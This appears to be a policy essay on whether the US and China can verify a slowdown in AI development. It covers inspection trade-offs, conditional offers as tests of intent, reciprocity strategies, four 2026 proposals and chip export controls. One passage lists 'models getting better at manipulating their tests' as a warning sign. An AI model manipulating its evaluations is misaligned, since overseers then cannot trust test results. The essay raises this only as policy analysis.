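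Deterrence also works only if China weighs the risks as the model assumes. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of escaping detection. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would impose a burden of about 5.2 on each country in the model, more than three times what it would accept. An official who thinks China might take that risk would want much more monitoring than the model requires.

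The threat to restart might also not be believable. Gan's main game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario behind the model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

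Gan's most questionable assumption, by contrast, may overstate how quickly the leader must detect cheating. Gan treats it as a decisive loss for the leader if the follower overtakes the leader's paused AI. Yet even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for three years, the leader in Gan's model still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only reaching that milestone matters, the follower gains little by cheating and the leader has more time to detect it.

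### When one country slows down alone

Gan also tests what happens if the leader adopts safety rules while the follower keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about how the race ends.

| Leader's policy | The first country to finish ends the danger from both | Both countries continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
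| Slow down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Give research 5% of computing power and safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |

In the first column, the risk ceiling and the rule about older models, which resembles the waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed, both raise the global risk, although they lower the risk from the leader's own AI. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then has time to reach the same dangerous level, and its safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly and does much better.

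This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish makes both countries' AI safe, perhaps by using its own AI to stop the other project. If both projects continue, neither rule raises the overall risk. The model also assumes that the follower never slows down and that three-quarters of the leader's danger comes in the second half of its progress, which takes about three months at full speed. So the result is a reason to be careful about when a waiting period applies, but it doesn't show that Amodei's proposal would backfire.

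In the second column, almost every policy leaves the world in great danger because the follower eventually builds the same technology with less safety research behind it. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month pause would fall from 94 to 47 percent. This strengthens the case for publishing safety methods even when China is racing.

### Inspections can expose secrets

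An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn how to defeat that country. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off prevents many agreements that would otherwise leave both sides better off. Sometimes any monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating also reveals so much that the country doing the monitoring would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

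Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, even though by 2003 it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Searching Saddam's palaces for weapons would also have revealed how guards protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons. If China refused to admit inspectors, that would likewise be weak evidence that it planned to cheat, because a sincere government could also fear for its military secrets or its hold on power.

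Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily count battleships in the shipyards, but checking aircraft and armies would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defenses were. Data centers share features with both kinds of force. They are large and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can often find them, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

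This trade-off makes Gan's results less encouraging, because the model's monitoring cost includes only money and effort. If each country's loss from exposed secrets equaled that cost, the total would double and no agreement would be possible. Leaks would also speed up diffusion from the leader to the follower, shortening the window the inspections were meant to protect.

Baker and colleagues propose testing models in small computing facilities that both countries help to secure. If China wanted to check an American model, it would supply and operate the computers, while American guards controlled everything that left the building. The company would load its model, and China would learn only whether the model had passed. Both countries could also agree on simple sensor designs, examine random samples of the sensors and physically limit what they could transmit.

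A similar idea helped produce the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections of any site at any time, then realized they didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. They settled for limited inspections, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Another option is a neutral organization that reports only whether each country is complying, but Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust it to keep out spies.

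Daley doubts that these methods can hide everything. A single "pass" reveals little, but a long series of results, combined with satellite images and hiring records, might reveal when a laboratory was preparing a new model. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, which is far from showing that a whole system could withstand a determined government. Better AI would help inspectors catch violations, but it would also help them infer what the other country wanted to keep secret. Governments that feared spying could then restrict access, and opponents of the agreement could use the resulting uncertainty to demand even more intrusive inspections.

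### How much certainty is enough?

Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that either number was correct. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

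American and Chinese experts could narrow such disagreements by testing verification methods together before formal negotiations begin. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI experts to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting unofficially. He also wants them to measure how quickly each method detects a violation and what information it leaks.

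The two countries could also begin with an agreement that only provided warning. Each would announce large training runs in advance and accept some monitoring, but could continue developing AI as fast as it liked. An undeclared run would still be dangerous, but American laboratories wouldn't have stopped work in the meantime, so Washington could accept less certainty of detecting one than it would need for a cap. But a country that expected a short lead to bring permanent dominance would have little reason to join, because its announcements would help its rival respond.

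## Can conditional offers reveal what China intends?

Washington could test China's intentions by offering an agreement that a government sincerely worried about catastrophic risk would accept but one feigning concern to gain an advantage would refuse. Under this conditional commitment, the United States would hold back only if China did something specified in return. Whether China's answer reveals anything depends on how much it would have to give up to meet the condition.

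### An offer that separates the two

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement to limit AI training is worth 10 to a sincere China and 4 to a rival one, before accounting for inspections. Washington insists on inspections, which would cost China money and expose some of its secrets.

| Cost of inspections to China | Sincere China's net gain | Rival's net gain | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
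| 2 | 8 | 2 | Both |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | Only a sincere China |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Neither |

An offer distinguishes a sincere China from a rival one if accepting it imposes a burden between 4 and 10. Below 4 both would sign, and above 10 both would refuse. An American official who wanted the talks to fail could therefore demand inspections with a burden of 12 and present China's refusal as proof of bad faith.

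The test also fails if a rival can cheat without being detected. A rival that doesn't take catastrophic risk seriously would then benefit from American restraint while continuing to train, so the deal might be worth 9 to it instead of 4. At an inspection cost of 6, it would gain 3 and sign. Only a cost between 9 and 10 would still distinguish it from a serious rival, and negotiators could not set the cost that precisely.

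Better inspections would restore the test. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, and a country that is caught gains nothing, cheating is worth 9(1 − d). When d is above one-third, that value falls below 6 and the rival refuses again. An offer can therefore test China's intentions only if inspections are good enough to make cheating worth less than refusing.

### What China's answer should do to beliefs

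Governments are less predictable than this, because ministries disagree and leaders misjudge their own interests. Suppose a sincere China would accept a well-designed offer 80 percent of the time and a rival would accept it 30 percent of the time. An official who starts at even odds should then reason as follows:

- After acceptance: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73 percent confidence that China is sincere
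- After refusal: 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45, or about 22 percent

Those are large changes, though whether they should alter American policy is a separate question. They also leave plenty of room for disagreement. An official who started at 20 percent would rise to 40 percent after an acceptance, the same estimate a colleague who started at 70 percent would reach after a refusal.

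### Why a sincere China might refuse

Inspections might harm a sincere China more than Washington thinks. If China's most capable data centers also do military work, the harm could be 11 instead of 6, and China would refuse even though it wanted a deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI that foreigners could audit.

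China might also doubt that the United States would keep its side of the agreement. If Beijing sees only a 50 percent chance of that, the agreement is worth 5 to a sincere China and 2 to a rival, so both now refuse inspections with a burden of 6. Washington would take the refusal as a sign of bad intentions rather than distrust. A demand with a burden between 2 and 5 would still distinguish a sincere China from a rival, but to choose it, American officials would have to know how little Beijing trusted them.

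Beijing could also refuse an offer because it suspects that American safety talk is a form of containment. A column in Jewish World Review quotes Matt Sheehan's warning that without some view of each other's work, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst".

Even if China were sincere, it might be unable to comply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that because of smuggling, Beijing may not know where all of its chips are. If it admitted this, American negotiators would probably assume that the missing chips were in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

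All these possibilities make a refusal less informative. If they reduced a sincere China's chance of accepting from 80 to 50 percent, a refusal would lower a 50 percent prior that China is sincere to only about 42 percent, instead of 22.

### Small steps instead of one large test

A government can also learn what a rival intends from a series of small exchanges. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed such exchanges for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), calling the approach graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One country announces a modest concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. The first country continues for a while even if the other doesn't respond, and takes larger steps if the other reciprocates. If the other exploits a step, the first country resists firmly, but no more than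 it needs to, and then resumes. It never gives up so much that it can't defend itself.

President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within a week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed in August. Atmospheric tests were easy to detect, so each side could tell whether the other was conducting them.

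Kokotajlo has moved toward a similar sequence for AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies first, see what China does, and seek a deal if China races ahead. One rule he suggests would limit research and training to 20 percent of frontier companies' computing power, down from perhaps half now, and require them to use the rest to serve customers. He guesses this would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent. That is a large first step by Osgood's standards, but Kokotajlo too sees Chinese laboratories as followers and expects China to gain little ground.

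Each small step provides only a little evidence. If a sincere China would reciprocate a step 60 percent of the time and a rival 40 percent, one reciprocated step raises the probability that China is sincere from 50 to 60 percent, and three in a row raise it to about 77 percent. But the 77 percent figure assumes that the three responses are independent, and a patient rival might reciprocate every small step to deceive Washington into trusting it with a larger one.

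The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a simpler form of reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He ran two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by researchers played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod thought it did well because it was never the first to defect, retaliated immediately, went back to cooperating once the other player did, and was easy to understand.

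Tit-for-tat does much worse when players misread each other. In Axelrod's game, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suppose China and the United States are both holding back, but American analysts mistake a test of a data center's cooling system for a training run. The United States responds by racing for a month. China races the next month, while the United States returns to restraint, and the two keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points each. A second mistake could leave both racing. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, each side averages 2.25 points in the long run, the same as if both had chosen their moves by coin toss every month.

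A more forgiving version, which ignores perhaps one apparent breach in ten, lets two cooperative countries recover from a mistake, but it also lets a rival get away with one breach in ten. Neither version responds to an unnoticed breach. If China trained in secret, the United States would see only restraint and keep copying it, getting 0 each time while China got 5. Osgood's method has a similar weakness, because China can't reward an American company for canceling a training run that China never knew about.

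### Four proposals from 2026

Between July and September 2026, four proposals set out ways for the US and China to prepare for or agree on slower AI development. They were "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the AI companies; the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026); Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026); and the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2040: Plan A".

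| Proposal | What triggers it | What the United States gives | What China gives | What Chinese acceptance would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Nothing yet | Support for developing tools to slow AI | Help with the same work | Very little |
| Center for American Progress | The start of talks | Alignment research, regular contact | The same | A little, if China kept publishing useful research |
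| Wagman | Agreed warning signs | A pause in specified work | The same | Little at signing, a lot if China then paused |
| Plan A | Alarming incidents that persuade a US president to act | Its lead, open research, audits | Open research, audits of nearly all its chips | Fear of AI or fear of losing the race |

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text and stresses that it calls for preparation, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and by September more than 1,300 people had signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the letter appeals to government because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

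The letter is vague about both the danger and the remedy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean models breaking into other companies or machines replacing humanity. Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it brought in more signatures. But wording that almost anyone can sign is useless as a test of China's intentions. Beijing could join the research while planning to use none of the resulting tools, or join to learn how American inspectors would look for hidden chips.

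**The five deliverables.** The Center for American Progress drew up its list for the September talks:

1. a channel for urgent safety warnings
2. a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
3. a working group on pacing AI, with a date for its next meeting
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and control
5. a statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control

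The summit produced the channel and a regular dialogue. These were among the easiest items to accept, so China's agreement to them is weak evidence of its intentions. The definition would require more, because the two sides would have to agree in advance on facts that would oblige them to act. The wording came from a late-August post by China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, which said that talks should begin by distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. If China were sincere, it would want that distinction to cover an escaped model wherever it was built, whereas a rival would want one that classed American export controls as competition and left its own laboratories alone. The two governments could therefore learn more from arguing over examples than from agreeing on general wording.

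Publishing research is the only deliverable that would require a substantial sacrifice. The think tank expects it could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, which makes it a good example of the unilateral first step Osgood recommended. But because the United States would publish either way, China would have no need to reciprocate, and its silence could simply mean that it was content to use American research without sharing its own.

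Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree on warning signs rather than negotiate a speed limit for AI. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or unusual jumps in the use of computing power. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached it. Cheating could still be possible, as long as it was easy enough to detect and the consequences were serious enough to deter it.

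Signing a conditional agreement is a weak test of China's intentions because China risks little by signing. Suppose that China would lose 8 by pausing and sees a 25 percent chance that the warning signs will ever appear. Its expected loss at signing is only 2, so in the first example both a sincere China, which values the agreement at 10, and a rival China, which values it at 4, would sign. If the signs did appear, pausing would mean losing the full 8. A sincere China would still pause, but a rival would not. Washington would learn which China it faced only when the danger was already close.

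The warning signs would also probably appear first in the United States, because American laboratories are ahead. A rival China could sign hoping to catch up while the Americans had to pause. The agreement could prevent this by making both countries pause whenever either reached a warning sign. China would then have to make a real sacrifice early on, so its response would reveal more about what it intends.

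The AI Futures Project released Plan A, a scenario that would delay superintelligence until 2040, on July 9, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the terms. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both could audit. A cap on AI capabilities would then rise at the same rate in both countries. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's newest data centers, perhaps because China's were in Canada and the United States' were in Mongolia.

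China's acceptance of these terms might not prove that it is sincere, even though it would be giving up a great deal. Kokotajlo gives two reasons why Beijing might accept. It might come to fear losing control of AI, or it might conclude that it was going to lose the race and prefer an enforced tie. In the second case, the deal might be worth far more than 4 to an instrumental rival, and the rival would sign too. The US would then learn more about how China rated its chances in the race than about how much it feared a catastrophe.

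Plan A is designed to make that difference matter less. The AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If those estimates are right, Washington could accept the deal without knowing why China had signed. Friedman doubts that the monitoring could be ready in time. He also points out that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that most attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. He adds that the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

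A refusal would also be ambiguous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the plan, notes that China already leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI threatens it. The essay also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's data centers. In the scenario, the two presidents settle one dispute, over a Chinese breakthrough, by bargaining and threatening each other by phone. Even a leader who was terrified of AI might hesitate to risk the national economy on that kind of negotiation. Kokotajlo replied that an imperfect deal would still be better than the present race, and that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want one.

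### Can China believe an American offer?

Beijing must judge American intentions from similar evidence, and much of it is discouraging. Asia Society notes that after the May summit, Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result while Washington issued no parallel statement. Trump's talk of winning the AI race and his resistance to new rules add to the doubt, although his administration reviews powerful models before release under a nominally voluntary system. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls his messages on AI safety mixed.

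American policy has also changed quickly. This summer, an administration that had opposed regulating AI used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, then let them return. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Kokotajlo and the Center for American Progress find this encouraging because it shows that Washington can act when worried. But Washington can impose or lift restrictions within weeks, and Chinese officials have to plan for both.

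Older agreements give them more reason for doubt. Astral Codex Ten mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama negotiated and Trump abandoned in 2018, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in New START in 2023, so the United States is not the only country whose commitments may not last.

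China has set a test of its own. The August post by China Central Television said that before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should prove that the rules bind American companies. It singled out Anthropic for investigation and outside audits. In theory this is a good test, because a United States that only wanted to hold China back would not want to restrict its own laboratories. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already done most of what the post asked. American models face more restrictions at home than Chinese ones, which the government's review system exempts if anyone can download them. An Illinois law will also require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028.

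Beijing can't check much of this, however, because the administration has kept its review system secret. Publishing the rules would be an easy first step, which China could verify by reading them. A law passed by Congress would be harder to get but harder for the next president to reverse, and Friedman argues that any lasting deal needs such legislation, along with concessions that either side can withdraw. In the earlier example, raising China's confidence in American promises from 50 to 70 percent would make the agreement worth 7 to a sincere China and 2.8 to a rival. Both had refused the inspection demand, which carries a burden of 6, but now a sincere China would accept it and a rival would not, so the demand would again distinguish them.

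## Can export controls and engagement work together?

Washington restricts China's access to advanced AI chips while asking Beijing to talk about AI safety. Easing these export controls is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for verified limits on Chinese AI. But the controls may make Beijing trust American offers less.

### How chip controls slow a developer

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for months. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The US government requires a license to export chips above a performance limit, including many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Other controls cover chipmaking machines, so that China can't easily produce its own chips.

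A developer with fewer chips can still catch up, but it takes longer. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a quarter of the computing power of its American competitor, and both quadruple their computing power every year. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. What each laboratory can do with its chips then grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3), so the Chinese laboratory reaches today's American level in

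log 4 / log 12 = 0.56 years, or about 7 months

With a tenth of American computing power, a Chinese laboratory would need about 11 months to match today's American models. Controls can therefore deprive a country of most of its computing power and still gain the United States only a modest lead. If controls stopped Chinese computing power from growing at all, the lead would be larger. A laboratory with a quarter of the American level would then need about 15 months to match today's American models, and it would fall further behind every year. Controls gain less if Chinese developers can distill American models.

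### From October 2022 to the H200

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China that stayed just inside the limits. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened the limits a year later.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided countries into three tiers. Each country in the middle tier would have had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it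 would not enforce the rule.

After meeting Xi later that year, Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials had presumed they would refuse applications to export such chips, but now they would judge each one separately. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and Chinese buyers had to keep unauthorized users off the chips.

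Washington loosened an important control without asking for any safety measure in return. Its conditions did not require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or announce large training runs.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department released the latest rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it in detail.

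Its main target is remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand. In May 2026, the bureau's guidance (BIS, 2026) made clear that exporters needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but renting remained legal.

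Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. By Perkins Coie's ratio, that is about 760 high-end chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would take about five months to do the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, and more than ten years to do 25 times as much. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments, but not for training a frontier model.

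The rule covers some obvious ways around the threshold. Data centers that work together over a network count as one. A data center that buys chips for local customers and later turns the chips over to a Chinese company also needs a license. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the curbs exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. These systems can run on the same chips as frontier training, so data centers will have to check that customers who claim the exemption aren't training something else.

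The second part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that middlemen will send them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia with less delay than a Malaysian one.

The third part covers chip design. A Chinese company could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, have it design a chip just below the legal limit, and order the chip from a factory in South Korea or Taiwan. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) explains how the old rules made this possible. The United States presumed that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer process or better was an advanced AI chip and needed a license. A manufacturer could overcome that presumption by checking the design itself,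 or by having an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Under the new rule, designers based in China, Russia, certain other countries or the five newly added ones lose both options and need approval or authorization from the US government. The rule also affects allies, because six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and honest designers in Singapore lose a quick route to production.

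### What the controls have achieved

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) concluded that the controls had slowed China's progress but would only delay its getting very powerful AI. Chinese developers were already matching the best American models within months, and the gap had narrowed. A more recent estimate, from the essay criticizing the AI Futures Project's Plan A, put the American lead at about eight months. Without the controls, China might have caught up completely, so the narrower gap doesn't show that they failed.

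Brundage and Werner found that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers to use them more efficiently. These efficiency gains may hurt the United States less than it seems, because DeepSeek published many of its methods and American laboratories can use those methods on far more chips.

The H200 sales are a good test of what happens when Washington relaxes a control. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that American officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to work faster. But in July Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August.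 Most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping, without explaining why, and reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25. At about $30,000 a chip, those sales would cover only 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia sold most of the waiting chips in other quarters or one of the numbers is wrong.

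Beijing is partly responsible for the low sales, which Bessent attributed to a lack of Chinese orders. Chinese companies need more computing power, but their government is holding back chips to reduce dependence on the United States. If the Hong Kong figure is right, it is holding back 12 times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country. Leaders who expected AI to decide the balance of power within a year or two would probably have let the chips in. Beijing may expect a longer contest, or it may fear relying on a supply that Washington could cut off again.

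The episode also weakens the argument that American controls drive China toward self-reliance, since Beijing kept pursuing it after Washington relaxed the controls. But Beijing's distrust may result from the earlier restrictions, in which case relaxing them for a few months would not have changed much.

It is harder to tell how good Chinese chips have become. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market. But market share is a poor measure of quality when the government keeps out the main competitor. AsiaOne reported that Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but he is defending a policy that depends on this being true.

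Smuggling makes the controls less effective, but its scale is uncertain. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If a tenth of that money had bought chips for China at $30,000 each, China would have gained 40,000 chips. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, but Washington didn't add Singapore to the licensing rules until November 2026.

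### Do the controls help against either kind of China?

Against a rival, the case for export controls is fairly simple. They preserve some of the American lead, and a rival would use any extra computing power to compete harder. If China is sincere about catastrophic risk, the controls give Beijing a reason to bargain, but they could also make a deal less likely by convincing it that the United States wants to keep China weak.

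The values from earlier examples give a rough idea of how large that second effect would have to be. Suppose the controls reduce Chinese computing power from a quarter to a tenth of the American level, which adds about four months to the US lead. Each month of lead is worth 1 point if China is sincere and 3 if it is a rival, so the extra lead is worth 4 or 12 points. A verified deal with a sincere China is worth 40 points more than a race. If China is certainly sincere, the controls do more harm than good when they lower the chance of a deal by more than 10 percentage points. An official who thinks China is equally likely to be sincere or a rival should keep the controls unless they lower the chance of a deal with a sincere China by more than 40 percentage points.

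The answer also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Suppose the controls slow China for five years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterward. They are a good policy if the most dangerous period comes within three years, and possibly a bad one if it comes in 15 years. Two officials could agree about Chinese intentions and still disagree about export controls because they expect powerful AI at different times.

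### Three ways to combine controls and talks

| Design | What the US gives up | If China is a rival | If China is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stay out of the talks | A bargaining tool | It gets no chips for empty promises | It has less reason to accept costly limits |
| The US eases controls in return for verified steps | Part of its lead | It may take the chips and then stop complying | It may accept inspections it would otherwise refuse |
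| Controls stay fixed, with separate safety channels | Freedom to tighten or reward quickly | It has time to find ways around them | It has less reason to fear a sudden cutoff |

One approach is to keep export controls out of the talks, as the United States did in September 2026. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing has long wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Excluding controls prevents a rival from trading promises that are easy to make for chips. This works well for an incident channel, which China has its own reasons to want, but it gives China little reason to accept a cap on training.

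Export controls and the AI talks are also less separate than they look. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry used that phrase for the November rule and said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. Beijing can link chips to the talks even if Washington doesn't. On the American side, the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he is right, the United States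 gave up some control to keep relations good and got no commitment in exchange.

**Easing controls for verified steps.** Washington has already traded one control for a Chinese concession, though not one on AI safety. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic devices, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026. A similar time limit would suit a safety deal, because the control would return automatically unless both sides renewed the deal.

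Adding chips to an offer can make it a worse test of China's intentions. In an earlier example, an agreement was worth 10 to a sincere China and 4 to a rival, so only the rival refused inspections with a burden of 6. If Washington added chips worth 3 to either type of China, the rival would gain 1 by signing and would sign too. Suppose instead that the inspections had a burden of 11, which even a sincere China would refuse without the chips. With them, a sincere China would gain 2 by signing, while a rival would still lose 4. Washington should therefore save its chips for offers with inspections so burdensome that a sincere China would otherwise refuse.

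The H200 may be the wrong thing to offer, since Beijing is turning it away. More advanced chips or chipmaking equipment would be more attractive, but the United States couldn't take them back if China later broke the deal.

Rented computing power would be safer to offer than chips. The operator of a data center in Malaysia can see how many chips a customer is using and cut the customer off within minutes. The November rule requires licenses for large rentals, so Washington could grant them to a Chinese laboratory that announced its training runs and admitted auditors. Without such an arrangement, the rule might push Chinese developers to train more of their models at home, where Americans can see less. Beijing might still refuse, because it is trying to avoid relying on a supply that Washington can cut off.

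Congress could also limit what a president can promise. According to the Associated Press, the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and one Senate proposal would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China. Beijing would have little reason to admit inspectors first if it thought Congress would then block the chips.

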